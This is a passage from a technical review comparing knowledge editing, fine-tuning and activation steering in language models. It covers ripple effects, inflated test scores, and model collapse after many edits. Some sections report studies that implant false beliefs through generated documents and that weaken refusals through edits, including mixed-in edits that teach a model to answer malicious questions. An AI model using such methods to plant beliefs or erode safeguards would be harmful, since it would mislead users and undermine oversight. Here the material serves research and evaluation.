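An edit specifies the answer to only one question. Many versions of the model would answer "Okoro" to that question, and they could give any answer to the Kestrel question. Ye and colleagues describe this as an identifiability problem because the edit alone does not determine which version is right. The version the developer gets depends on the editing method and on how the model already stores its knowledge.

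Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a way to measure whether a model stores two facts alike. For each fact, they calculate the gradient of the probability of its original answer, which shows how much each weight affects that answer. They then take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

similarity = gₓ·gᵧ / (|gₓ| |gᵧ|)

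Here gₓ is the gradient for the edited fact, gᵧ is the gradient for the related one, and |g| is the length of a gradient g. If a small edit moves the weights along gₓ, the probability of the related answer changes roughly in proportion to gₓ·gᵧ. A similarity near 1 means the probabilities of the two answers rise or fall together, and a similarity of 0 means the edit has almost no effect on the related answer.

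Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (3, 4) for Northgate's chief executive, (4, 3) for Northgate's founder, and (−4, 3) for the Kestrel question. The chief executive's gradient has a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, with the founder's and zero with the Kestrel question's. An edit along (3, 4) would disturb the model's answer about the founder, which should stay the same, and leave the Kestrel answer out of date.

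This argument is only approximate for ROME and MEMIT, which don't simply follow the gradient, so Qin and colleagues tested it on RippleEdits. With ROME on LLaMA 2 7B, the correlation between gradient similarity and the rise in the log probability of the correct consequence was 0.80. It was 0.85 when they divided that rise by the rise for the edited fact.

The correlation of 0.85 is the highest of the 12 that Qin and colleagues report. The same ratio gave correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11 in three other tests, probably because dividing by a small number can produce extreme values. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extremes, were between 0.46 and 0.64 in those tests. The other two measures of propagation gave correlations of 0.50 to 0.82. Gradient similarity seems to be a useful predictor of propagation, although Qin and colleagues did not test whether changing the similarity changes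 propagation.

Gradient similarity also helps explain some odd mistakes. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for such a statement and its negation were very similar. Models also answered "Syria" when asked what language he speaks, and the gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the one for "Arabic" was. In a model that handles English and Chinese, edits in one language often failed to reach the other, and most of the gradient similarities between the two languages were close to zero.

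*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found the same trouble with negation in locate-and-edit methods. When asked questions that meant the opposite of the edit, the edited models still tended to give the inserted answer. Some edits counted as successful may therefore be shortcuts from the subject's name to the new answer, which fits the earlier finding that ROME's update depends mostly on the subject rather than the question.

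### Which edits leak most

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, studied ROME's leakage in small models trained only on invented facts, so the researchers knew everything the models had learned. The facts covered 200 entities linked by 50 kinds of relation. After a ROME edit, the models kept at least 99% of facts that shared the edited relation, such as who runs a rival company, but only 17% to 57% of facts that shared the edited subject.

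Edits to subjects with many links did the most damage. The correlation between a subject's number of links and the overall loss of accuracy was 0.82 to 0.94 in models where a few entities had most of the links, as in real knowledge, but only 0.26 to 0.33 in models where the links were spread more evenly. Edits to well-connected subjects probably do more damage partly because leakage falls mainly on the subject's own facts, and these subjects have more facts to lose.

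Damage also tended to be greater when the edit had to move the model's internal representation of the subject further, which Takahashi and colleagues interpret as a sign that the subject was firmly embedded. In the models with a few highly connected entities, this correlation was 0.64 with 6 layers and 0.71 with 12, but it disappeared with 24 layers (−0.05), so it may not hold in large models. The subject's other facts were more likely to change if their relation resembled the edited one. If real models behave the same way, changing a company's chief executive is more likely to alter what the model says about its chairman than about its address.

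Leakage can also reach facts that have no link to the edited one. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found that edits mainly affect facts whose embeddings (the vectors that represent them) are similar to the edited fact's, whether or not a database connects the two. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, found that editing a single biased sentence into a model can also lower its overall fairness, even in answers about groups the sentence doesn't mention. Tests of general knowledge and reasoning showed little of this damage.

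### Can published success rates be trusted?

Many editing studies measure success with teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester appends the correct answer to the question, and the model predicts every token of the answer in one pass. Each prediction is therefore based on the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones.

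Suppose that in normal use, an edited model would begin its answer to the Northgate question with "David" and go on to name the wrong person. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies "Daniel" instead, and the model may then predict "Okoro". If the score is the share of matching tokens and each name is one token, the model scores 50%. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it doesn't score anything the model would have added.

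Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six methods to correct Llama 2 7B's wrong answers to questions from ordinary question-answering datasets, editing one fact at a time. The average success rate was 38.5% under realistic testing, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. The average across three models also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so harder questions were not the main reason for the drop.

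They then changed the conditions for Llama 3 8B. Each row of this table keeps the changes in the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning method:

| Testing conditions | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Task instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| The model continues from its own earlier tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Another model judges the answer as right or wrong | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
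| The model's answer runs to its natural end | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Removing teacher forcing lowered the scores by 8 to 14 points. Letting the model finish its answer lowered them by another 18 to 23 points, because it often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. In some of these cases the model had learned the fact but failed to stop after stating it, though users would still see these failures.

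The usual test inflated FT-M's score about as much as ROME's and MEMIT's, which is reassuring for a comparison between kinds of repair. It inflated the score far more for GRACE, the lookup-table method, whose score fell from 99.8% to zero.

Teacher forcing can also hide a model's rejection of an edit. In an example from *CRANE* (2026), researchers tried to make a model that reasons about images identify a Mexican university library as an Oxford college. The edit looked almost perfect under teacher forcing, but when the model wrote freely, its reasoning correctly identified the building and explicitly rejected the new answer.

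More realistic testing can also raise scores. Ye and colleagues found that recent chat models applied edited facts to their consequences much more often when they could reason in steps. Earlier tests required an immediate answer, so they probably understated how well edits propagate in current models.

Two other flaws are easier to miss. Singh tried every available response to 1,689 questions from three datasets and found no question that could be answered correctly only by ignoring the stored edits. Questions like these can't test whether an editing system ignores edits that don't apply. Singh also found that a popular editing toolkit, under one setting, restores the original weights before it finishes, so a researcher who tests the model afterwards would be scoring the unedited version.

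### Does fine-tuning on one sentence do any better?

Defenders of targeted edits can point out that fine-tuning on one sentence doesn't propagate well either, and the evidence largely supports them. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, divided the RippleEdits questions by whether the answer appears in the edit itself. With the edit "Daniel Okoro is the chief executive of Northgate", the answer to the Kestrel question appears there, but Okoro's birthplace does not. A model can get the first kind right just by becoming more likely to say "Okoro". These are the scores for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

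| Repair | Should change, answer in the edit | Should change, answer not in the edit | Should stay the same, answer not in the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuning, three layers | 41.8% | 9.7% | 26.3% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |

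Fine-tuning on the sentence greatly improved accuracy only on questions whose answer the model could copy. On the others, it did no better than the unedited model, and MEMIT did only slightly better. Training all the weights also caused the most leakage. This probably explains why LoRA did well on questions like the Kestrel one in Shi's tests but worse than AlphaEdit on questions like Okoro's birthplace.

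PropMEND does better because its second network is trained on thousands of edits paired with their consequences. Like MEND's, this network learns how to adjust the gradient. It seems to learn particular kinds of consequence more than propagation in general. On a second dataset, PropMEND's accuracy on propagation questions was 64.0% when the entities and relations had appeared in its training, and 17.7% when both were new.

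Fine-tuning works better when the developer supplies more than one sentence about the new fact. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models often generalise more flexibly from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information. Fine-tuning improved when they had a model draw inferences from the facts and added those to the training data. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* reports that new facts generalised better when the model learned them from background stories than from bare statements.

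However, a model can give a wrong answer about a fact it has learned. In controlled experiments, *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model could produce a fact when prompted one way but not another, and that changing only the context could recover it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, made the most direct comparison between rich training data and a targeted edit. They tried to make a 70-billion-parameter Llama model believe 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world where it was true. For fine-tuning, another model turned the description into 40,000 varied documents. For the targeted edit, which used AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence edits. They also tried stating the claim in a persuasive prompt.

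The researchers then gave the models tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven. The fine-tuned and prompted models usually acted on the new claim, but the models edited with AlphaEdit seldom did. When another model argued against the claim, prompted models often abandoned it, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it unless it was blatantly false. An important reason fine-tuning worked was that the documents were varied.

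AlphaEdit was at some disadvantage, because it was designed for simple facts and was given far less text. But the comparison shows that fine-tuning can make a fact reach distant consequences if the developer generates enough data. At first, though, the fine-tuned models also brought up the new claim in answers to unrelated questions. To limit this side effect, Slocum and colleagues had to add a marker to each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.

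## When many facts must change, does editing do less damage than fine-tuning?

Locate-and-edit methods can insert thousands of facts, but their damage accumulates, and several published versions have ruined a model within about a thousand edits. Fine-tuning looked no better until 2025, when researchers found that editing studies had used an unusual training method. Ordinary training preserves general ability better than the best-known editing methods when it is confined to a small part of the network. Both kinds of repair can cause damage that the usual tests don't detect.

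### How errors accumulate

Suppose that Northgate's new chief executive is one of 1,000 corrections, and that the developer makes them one at a time with ROME. Every edit adds an update to the same weight matrix, which after n edits is

Wₙ = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

Each update also slightly shifts the outputs for similar keys. If each edit shifts a certain output by 1% of its length in a random direction, the shifts partly cancel, and after 1,000 edits the output has moved by about √1,000 × 1%, or 32%. If the shifts all point the same way, it has moved by 1,000%.

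Later edits also damage earlier ones. An edit about Northgate's rival also changes the output for Northgate, which may undo the earlier edit that named Okoro. MEMIT reduces this problem by calculating one update for a batch of facts, but successive batches can still interfere with each other.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested three ways of adding 10,000 facts from ZsRE to GPT-J. MEMIT inserted them all at once and succeeded on 96.7%. ROME inserted them one by one and succeeded on 21.0%, and the model then answered only 0.9% of unrelated questions correctly. Simple fine-tuning succeeded on 69.6% and did almost as well as MEMIT on the unrelated questions (24.1% against 26.6%). Meng and colleagues thought fine-tuning probably beat ROME because fine-tuning applied its objective only once.

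Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, tracked how large GPT2-XL's edited weights became, as measured by their L1 norm. Over a long series of edits, the norm grew by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT. When the researchers cancelled part of the update, the model's internal representations moved back towards those of the unedited model, which suggests that the excess change causes damage.

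Fine-tuning changed the norm of the weights by at most 0.27%. The contrast with editing is less informative than it looks, because Xu and colleagues did not compare the methods at an equal number of learned facts, and weights can change a lot without getting larger.

### The first reports of collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that the model at first slowly loses earlier edits and general abilities, then suddenly loses nearly everything. With MEMIT, the sudden loss began after about 1,400 edits, later than with ROME. But GPT2-XL had lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before that.

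With ROME, a single "disabling edit" could wreck a model. MEMIT was more robust. When the researchers took an edit that had triggered a collapse and made it first, the model kept working, so the edits that had originally come before it must have contributed to the failure.

Some of this damage came from ROME's original code rather than its method. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that a new implementation preserved GPT-J's performance on other tasks through a long series of edits. The edits also generalised better, although slightly fewer succeeded.

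An editing method can avoid accumulation by leaving the weights unchanged. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a small separate network to replace the model's internal representation of an edited subject whenever its name appears in the prompt. They report that Llama 2 and Mistral models kept their general abilities with 10,000 edits active at once. Because the replacement depends on the subject's name, asking who runs the firm that makes the Kestrel would presumably not trigger the Northgate edit.

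### Judging which documents to believe

Companies often connect a language model to a search system that retrieves documents for each question. These documents can contradict the model's memory. Anand tested whether 1,000 edits change how a model responds to such contradictions about facts that nobody edited.

The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the edits came from CounterFact. Anand compared MEMIT and AlphaEdit with LoRA at two strengths, which the results below call gentle and aggressive. The test used 174 facts that the model knew well and that shared no subject with the edits. For each fact, Anand wrote four passages. One agreed with the model's memory, and the other three gave the same alternative answer but presented it as a genuine update, a plain claim or a claim with unsupported authority. The measure was

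M = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

If the model gives the alternative a probability of 0.6 and its own answer 0.2, M is log 3, or about 1.1, and the model follows the passage. If the probabilities are swapped, M is −1.1 and the model answers from memory.

These margins varied less after editing. For the plain false claims, their standard deviation fell to 62% of its original value with MEMIT and 64% with gentle LoRA. MEMIT made the model more credulous on average and gentle LoRA made it more stubborn, but both made it worse at telling the situations apart.

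To see whether this mattered, Anand ranked the decisions by confidence and calculated the error rate on only the most confident ones, then on progressively more of them. The area under the resulting curve is a kind of average error. With gentle LoRA, this area rose by 0.107, and the error rate on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. This is a serious problem for a developer who lets a model answer only when it is confident.

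The table's last column comes from a more realistic test, in which the model wrote its own answers using retrieved documents. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| After 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in average error | Accuracy with retrieved documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edits | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 | 59.2% |
| Random noise of matching size | 62.5% | 9.9 | 0.005 | Not reported |
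| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 | 47.1% |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 11.5 | 0.102 | 45.4% |
| Aggressive LoRA | 61.0% | 39.2 | 0.124 | Not reported |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 30.7 | 0.164 | 2.9% |

Gentle LoRA did not change the model's MMLU score, but it lowered accuracy with retrieved documents by about 12 percentage points. MEMIT lowered that accuracy by about 14 points. Neither repair is clearly less harmful, because LoRA did better on MMLU and MEMIT did far better on perplexity.

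The exact match on MMLU is also a little less impressive than it sounds. All the scores are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. MEMIT's drop is then only nine questions, which could be chance. The drop ranged from 1.75 to 5.5 points when Anand changed the order of the edits.

### Is it just general damage?

To test whether any disturbance of the weights makes a model worse at judging documents, Anand added random noise to the same layers, matching the size of the edits' updates. The noise did almost no harm.

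Even with that control, edits might simply be more destructive than noise of the same size, so Anand increased the noise in five steps. The strongest noise cut MMLU to 37.25% and raised perplexity to 26.0, but it raised average error by only 0.088. MEMIT and gentle LoRA raised average error more while lowering MMLU far less. This is good evidence that editing causes a specific kind of damage.

Another control trained the model on shuffled answers, pairing each fact with the answer to a different one. After 100 edits, this narrowed the margins as much as aggressive LoRA had. Anand therefore treats the narrowing under aggressive LoRA as a by-product of training, not an effect of the new facts. After 1,000 edits, training on shuffled answers wrecked the model, so this control could not show whether the same explanation holds for the longer series.

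The damage from MEMIT was spread across the five layers it changed. Applying any one layer's update alone had almost no effect on the margins, and removing one layer's update undid only about half of the effect, so a developer could not fix the problem by restoring a single layer.

The retrieval test was deliberately hard. The search system always returned a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, which would be unusual in practice. The size of the effect is also uncertain outside Qwen. On a Mistral model, gentle LoRA raised average error by between 0.047 and 0.149, depending only on the order of the edits, though the matching noise always did much less harm.

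### Collapse with perfect edit scores

Anand tried five combinations of model and method, and three of them fell to about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. These were AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.25%) and aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.25%). Edit success stayed at 100% throughout and locality looked normal, so a study that reported only these usual scores would have counted all three as successes.

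AlphaEdit's result depended heavily on batch size. When Anand applied the edits in batches of 200, MMLU fell only to 57.5%, but with batches of 50 it fell to 22.75%. Larger batches mean fewer separate updates, so this fits the explanation that errors build up from one update to the next. The order of the edits also mattered. MMLU was 51.75% after one order and 24.5% after another.

Anand estimated the statistics for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 20,000 samples instead of the published 100,000, which may have contributed to the damage. But Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) also found severe damage when they independently tested AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, the model's average score on five general benchmarks fell from 58.5% to 17.5%.

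That test also helps explain the perfect edit scores. When Yang and colleagues had the model write its own answers, it produced only 32.2% of the new facts. The usual CounterFact score only compares the new answer with the old one, so a badly damaged model can still pass.

### Safety after harmless edits

Long series of edits can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the edits are unrelated to safety. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, inserted harmless CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to malicious questions. The unedited model did so 12.3% of the time. With AlphaEdit, the rate was unchanged after 500 edits but rose to 14.0% after 1,000 and 21.0% after 2,000. It then fell to 17.9% after 2,500, which the researchers think may reflect a general loss of ability. With MEMIT, the rate was only 14.9% after 2,500 edits.

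The effect on Qwen3-4B was also slow to appear. The unedited model gave unsafe answers 9.7% of the time. After 3,000 edits the rate was 15.6% with AlphaEdit and still 9.7% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit caused this model to collapse at 3,500 edits.

A small number of harmful edits did much more damage. Wang and colleagues mixed in edits that taught the model to answer malicious questions affirmatively. When these made up 5% of 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, unsafe answers rose to 25.9% with MEMIT and 45.0% with AlphaEdit. Changing few weights did not keep the effects narrow, just as training a tiny LoRA can cause emergent misalignment.

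The study proposes a method, SAME, that pushes each update towards the internal representations that accompany safe answers and avoids directions that existing refusals depend on. It kept the rate in Llama 3 8B between 12.0% and 12.6% through 2,500 harmless edits. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, but the study doesn't compare it with editing, so it doesn't show which is safer.

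### Fine-tuning with ordinary epochs

Most editing research uses fine-tuning as a weak baseline that a new method beats. Yang and colleagues looked at the code behind these comparisons and found that it did not train models in the normal way.

Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole dataset several times, in passes called epochs. The editing studies instead trained the model on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved on to the next and never returned to earlier facts. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training and the ordinary kind breadth-first.

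They tested the difference by using FT-M, an existing fine-tuning method, to teach 1,000 ZsRE facts to Llama 3 8B. They kept the batch size at one and changed only the order of training. Success rose from 75.3% to 99.7%, and from 67.2% to 91.8% on rephrasings. On Mistral 7B, success rose from 41.1% to 100%. With AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, success on the Llama model rose from 3.8% to 90.5%.

To find out why, they split the facts into five groups of 200. At the end of depth-first training, the model still got 96% of the last group right but only 51% of the first, because training on later facts had overwritten earlier ones. With ordinary epochs, it got 97% to 99% of every group right.

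Even with the improved order of training, the Llama model averaged 39.3% on the five general benchmarks, compared with 57.3% before any edits. Larger batches recovered much of this loss, though they slightly reduced success on rephrasings. When a model trains on one fact at a time, each step depends on the peculiarities of that fact. Averaging over a batch of facts makes the steps steadier.

Yang and colleagues then tried training 160 different parts of Llama 3 8B (five choices of component in each of 32 layers) and repeated the search in two other models. Training almost any of these parts taught the model nearly all the facts. Hase and colleagues likewise found that edits can work in many layers, whether or not tracing identifies those layers. But training one MLP matrix in a later layer usually did the least harm to general ability, while training larger components or earlier layers helped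 the new facts generalise to rephrasings.

Their final method, LocFT-BF, combines ordinary epochs, larger batches and a single well-chosen location. These are the results after 3,000 ZsRE facts, with every model writing its own answers. "Ability" is the average score on the five general benchmarks:

| Repair | Llama 3 8B: success | Llama 3 8B: ability | Mistral 7B: success | Mistral 7B: ability | Qwen2.5-7B: success | Qwen2.5-7B: ability |
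| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 57.3% | – | 44.8% | – | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 25.7% | 24.3% | 18.1% | 39.6% | 47.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 54.7% | 3.3% | 15.1% | 2.7% | 16.3% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 98.5% | 40.4% | 96.4% | 16.1% | 99.2% | 59.1% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 57.0% | 98.9% | 42.7% | 98.9% | 59.1% |

LocFT-BF taught the models more facts than either editing method and did less damage, so a weaker repair can't explain the difference in damage. After LocFT-BF changed 100,000 facts in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the model answered 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of the rephrasings correctly, and its general ability score fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

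Restricting the training to a few weights was essential for two of the three models. Training all the weights on the same facts ruined Mistral 7B and badly damaged Llama 3 8B, although it did not harm Qwen2.5-7B. The full-weight runs used different training software, but LocFT-BF gave similar results in that software. LocFT-BF falls between fine-tuning and targeted editing. It trains only a few weights, as a targeted edit does, but the researchers chose those weights by trying many locations and measuring the results, so they did not need to know where the model stores a fact.

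Yang and colleagues measured general ability instead of the usual locality score, so we don't know how many neighbouring facts changed. In Shi's tests of single edits, LoRA preserved fewer than half of the neighbouring facts. Yang and colleagues also didn't test whether the model learned the logical consequences of the new facts, or whether it could still judge retrieved documents. Anand's LoRA learned one fact at a time, the training method that Yang and colleagues criticise, so that experiment is worth repeating with ordinary epochs.

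The method also relies on having many facts available together. When new corrections arrive over time, Yang and colleagues suggest adding them to the existing dataset and retraining on all of it. The reported speed for Llama 3 8B is 0.27 seconds per fact, compared with 12.3 seconds for AlphaEdit. Retraining on 3,000 facts with their method would take about 14 minutes, so even frequent retraining could be practical.

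### A study that favours editing

Park and Jo reached the opposite conclusion about rephrasings. They tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in any order. They compared an adapted version of MEMIT with fine-tuning that limits how much the weights can change, and chose the limit that worked best for fine-tuning.

After 500 CounterFact edits, fine-tuning succeeded on 99% of the original prompts but only 28% of the rephrasings. MEMIT succeeded on 91% and 56%, and an improved version that also prepares the edit for partly filled-in answers reached 95% and 64%. Both methods left general ability almost unchanged. Fine-tuning preserved slightly more neighbouring facts (22%, against 18–19% for MEMIT and about 18% before any edits).

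Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the methods are trained to handle rephrasings. CounterFact makes many of its "rephrasings" by placing irrelevant text in front of the original prompt. MEMIT optimizes its new value on prompts with random text in front of them, while fine-tuning normally uses only the bare prompt. MEMIT is therefore, in effect, trained on the kind of prompt that CounterFact tests.

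Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary language models. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B, LocFT-BF succeeded on 11.8% of rephrasings and MEMIT on 40.9%. When they gave LocFT-BF five versions of each prompt with random text in front, as MEMIT does, its score rose to 44.9%, passing MEMIT's. It also overtook MEMIT on Llama 3 8B (50.9% against 48.5%). General ability hardly changed.

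This may not account for the whole gap. Park and Jo also tested 200 facts from another dataset, KAMEL, for which they wrote real paraphrases. Fine-tuning and MEMIT each succeeded on 60% of the original prompts, but fine-tuning succeeded on only 21% of the paraphrases and MEMIT on 36%. Training with random text might still help with real paraphrases, but nobody has shown that it would close this gap in a diffusion model. MEMIT preserved fewer neighbouring facts than fine-tuning did, 12% against 18%. The simplest precaution for a developer is to fine-tune on several wordings of each fact.

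### Do edits survive later fine-tuning?

Developers often keep training a model after correcting it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited several models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned them on commonsense reasoning or multi-step questions, neither of which was meant to change the edited facts. Across 254 configurations, the edits usually faded.

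Fine-tuning after the edits tended to weaken AlphaEdit's edits more than MEMIT's. With 100 ZsRE edits to Llama 2 7B, LoRA training lowered AlphaEdit's success from 93.3% to 58.0% and MEMIT's from 86.0% to 76.3%. With 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit's success fell from 93.2% to 50.5%.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the cause is AlphaEdit's main protection, which confines edits to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Later training does little to preserve those directions, so it can easily overwrite the edits. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

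How well edits survive fine-tuning also depends on the model. Fine-tuning all the weights barely affected 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, whose success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.7%. The same kind of training reduced the success rate of 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 from 86.0% to 22.7%. In general, fine-tuning changed the models' activations far more than editing had, and in nearly unrelated directions. The edits that survived tended to be those that had produced larger changes.

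When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model does not always return to its old answer. One edit changed the model's answer about where an artist worked from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Some edits that had failed began to work after fine-tuning, perhaps because it had erased other edits that conflicted with them.

The paper also reports, surprisingly, that fine-tuning only the edited layers removes more edits than fine-tuning every layer. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, edit success was 57.8% after training the edited layers and 90.55% after training all of them. But 90.55% is exactly the figure for GPT2-XL in the paper's main table. The same table's figures for Llama 2 are between 48.6% and 56.9%, and if those are right, training only the edited layers did not remove more edits. The surprising result may therefore be a copying mistake. The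 overall pattern, that edits fade after fine-tuning, is more reliable than any single number.

Cheng and colleagues did not run the same test on facts taught by fine-tuning, so their results don't show that edits are more fragile. Models can forget fine-tuned facts too. In the depth-first experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model had forgotten roughly half of the first 200 facts by the time it had learned the other 800. After any further training, a developer would need to retest the old corrections, whether they came from editing or fine-tuning.

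## Does steering a model's activations avoid side effects?

Activation steering doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't erode stored knowledge the way a long series of edits can. It still has many side effects while it is active. In the broadest comparison so far, no steering method produced more of the intended behaviour than prompting without also doing more damage. Whether steering does better than fine-tuning depends heavily on the steering method.

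### Making a steering direction

Suppose a developer wants a model to give shorter answers. The usual recipe starts with two sets of prompts, one that asks for brief answers and one that does not. The developer runs the model on both, records the activations h at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average h with brief answers) − (average h with ordinary answers)

To steer the model, the developer adds this direction to the activations at the same layer while the model writes:

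h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers the model away from brevity. If each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for brief answers and (1, 2) for ordinary ones, v would be (3, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) would become (3.5, 1.5). Persona vectors are directions of this kind that represent character traits such as sycophancy.

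Steering is attractive in practice because a developer can derive a direction from a few examples, without any training, and change its strength from one request to the next. Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) calls this kind of control local and reversible, but notes that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with each other or with prompts, and seldom with fine-tuning.

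"Local" describes where the change enters the network better than it describes the effects. Every later layer reads the altered activations. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives an approximation for small changes:

change in a later feature ≈ α (g·v)

Here g lists how sensitive that feature is to each number in the activation. Steering leaves the feature unchanged only if g and v are at right angles. The method for computing v doesn't ensure this for any feature, and v also includes whatever else differs between the two sets of examples. If the brief answers are also blunter, v will include some bluntness.

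### Using a sparse-autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder may provide cleaner directions. It splits an activation into features, then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. A developer can pick a feature that seems to represent brevity and use its direction as v.

Another option is to clamp the feature, which means holding its strength at a fixed value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the steps. The developer replaces the feature's strength, rebuilds the activation, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture of the original. The result simplifies to

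h′ = h + (c − z)w

where z is the feature's current strength, c is the chosen value and w is its direction. If c is 10 and the feature is at 2, clamping adds 8w. If the feature is already at 12, clamping subtracts 2w, so an attempt to strengthen a behaviour can weaken it where it was strongest. Duan avoids this by adding the same amount every time.

### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Most studies check a steered model on a few hand-picked measures. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how steering each of 67 behaviours, from concision and empathy to detecting harmful intent, affected all the others. It used two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B.

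Ong and colleagues made a direction for each behaviour from average differences in activations and tried it at five strengths, all within the range where the text stayed readable. The 96 test prompts covered ambiguous requests, coding, documents, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful questions. Each model wrote about 128,000 answers, and a separate model scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4. Each entry in their "cross-effect matrix" is the slope of a behaviour's score against the steering strength.

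Between 47 and 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model, responded reliably to their own direction. Steering one of these significantly changed 33% to 50% of the other behaviours (about 22 to 33). The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, though a few in the smaller Gemma model exceeded one point. Some behaviours were much easier than others to steer without side effects. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only nine.

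In a small control test, steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The side effects must therefore come from what the steering directions represent rather than from merely disturbing the activations.

Some of these changes are successful propagation rather than leakage. Steering the smaller Gemma model towards minimal answers lowered its use of examples by 0.92 points, which is more or less what a minimal answer requires. Ong and colleagues count every change outside the steered behaviour as a side effect, so their figures include some changes of this kind. One pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. But removing this pattern left roughly half of the significant effects largely unchanged, and differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the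 effects.

The scores also depend on an AI judge. A second judge agreed with it closely, but a human rater's ordering met the researchers' threshold for agreement on only four of the 15 behaviours checked. It still seems safe to conclude that steering has many side effects, but the exact size of each is less certain.

Steering towards harmless goals, such as a particular output style, can also weaken refusals, according to several studies that Ong and colleagues cite.

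### Why comparing directions does not predict the effects

Comparing a new steering direction with the directions for behaviours a developer wants to protect predicts side effects poorly. In theory, if two directions are nearly at right angles, steering along one should leave the other behaviour alone. But in Ong and colleagues' tests, the ordinary cosine similarity between directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. The best refinement also differed between models, so a developer could not have known which to use without first measuring the side effects.

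Similarity scores mispredict some side effects partly because each pair of traits has only one score, while the side effect can depend on which trait is steered. Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. For those pairs, a single score must be wrong about one of the two effects.

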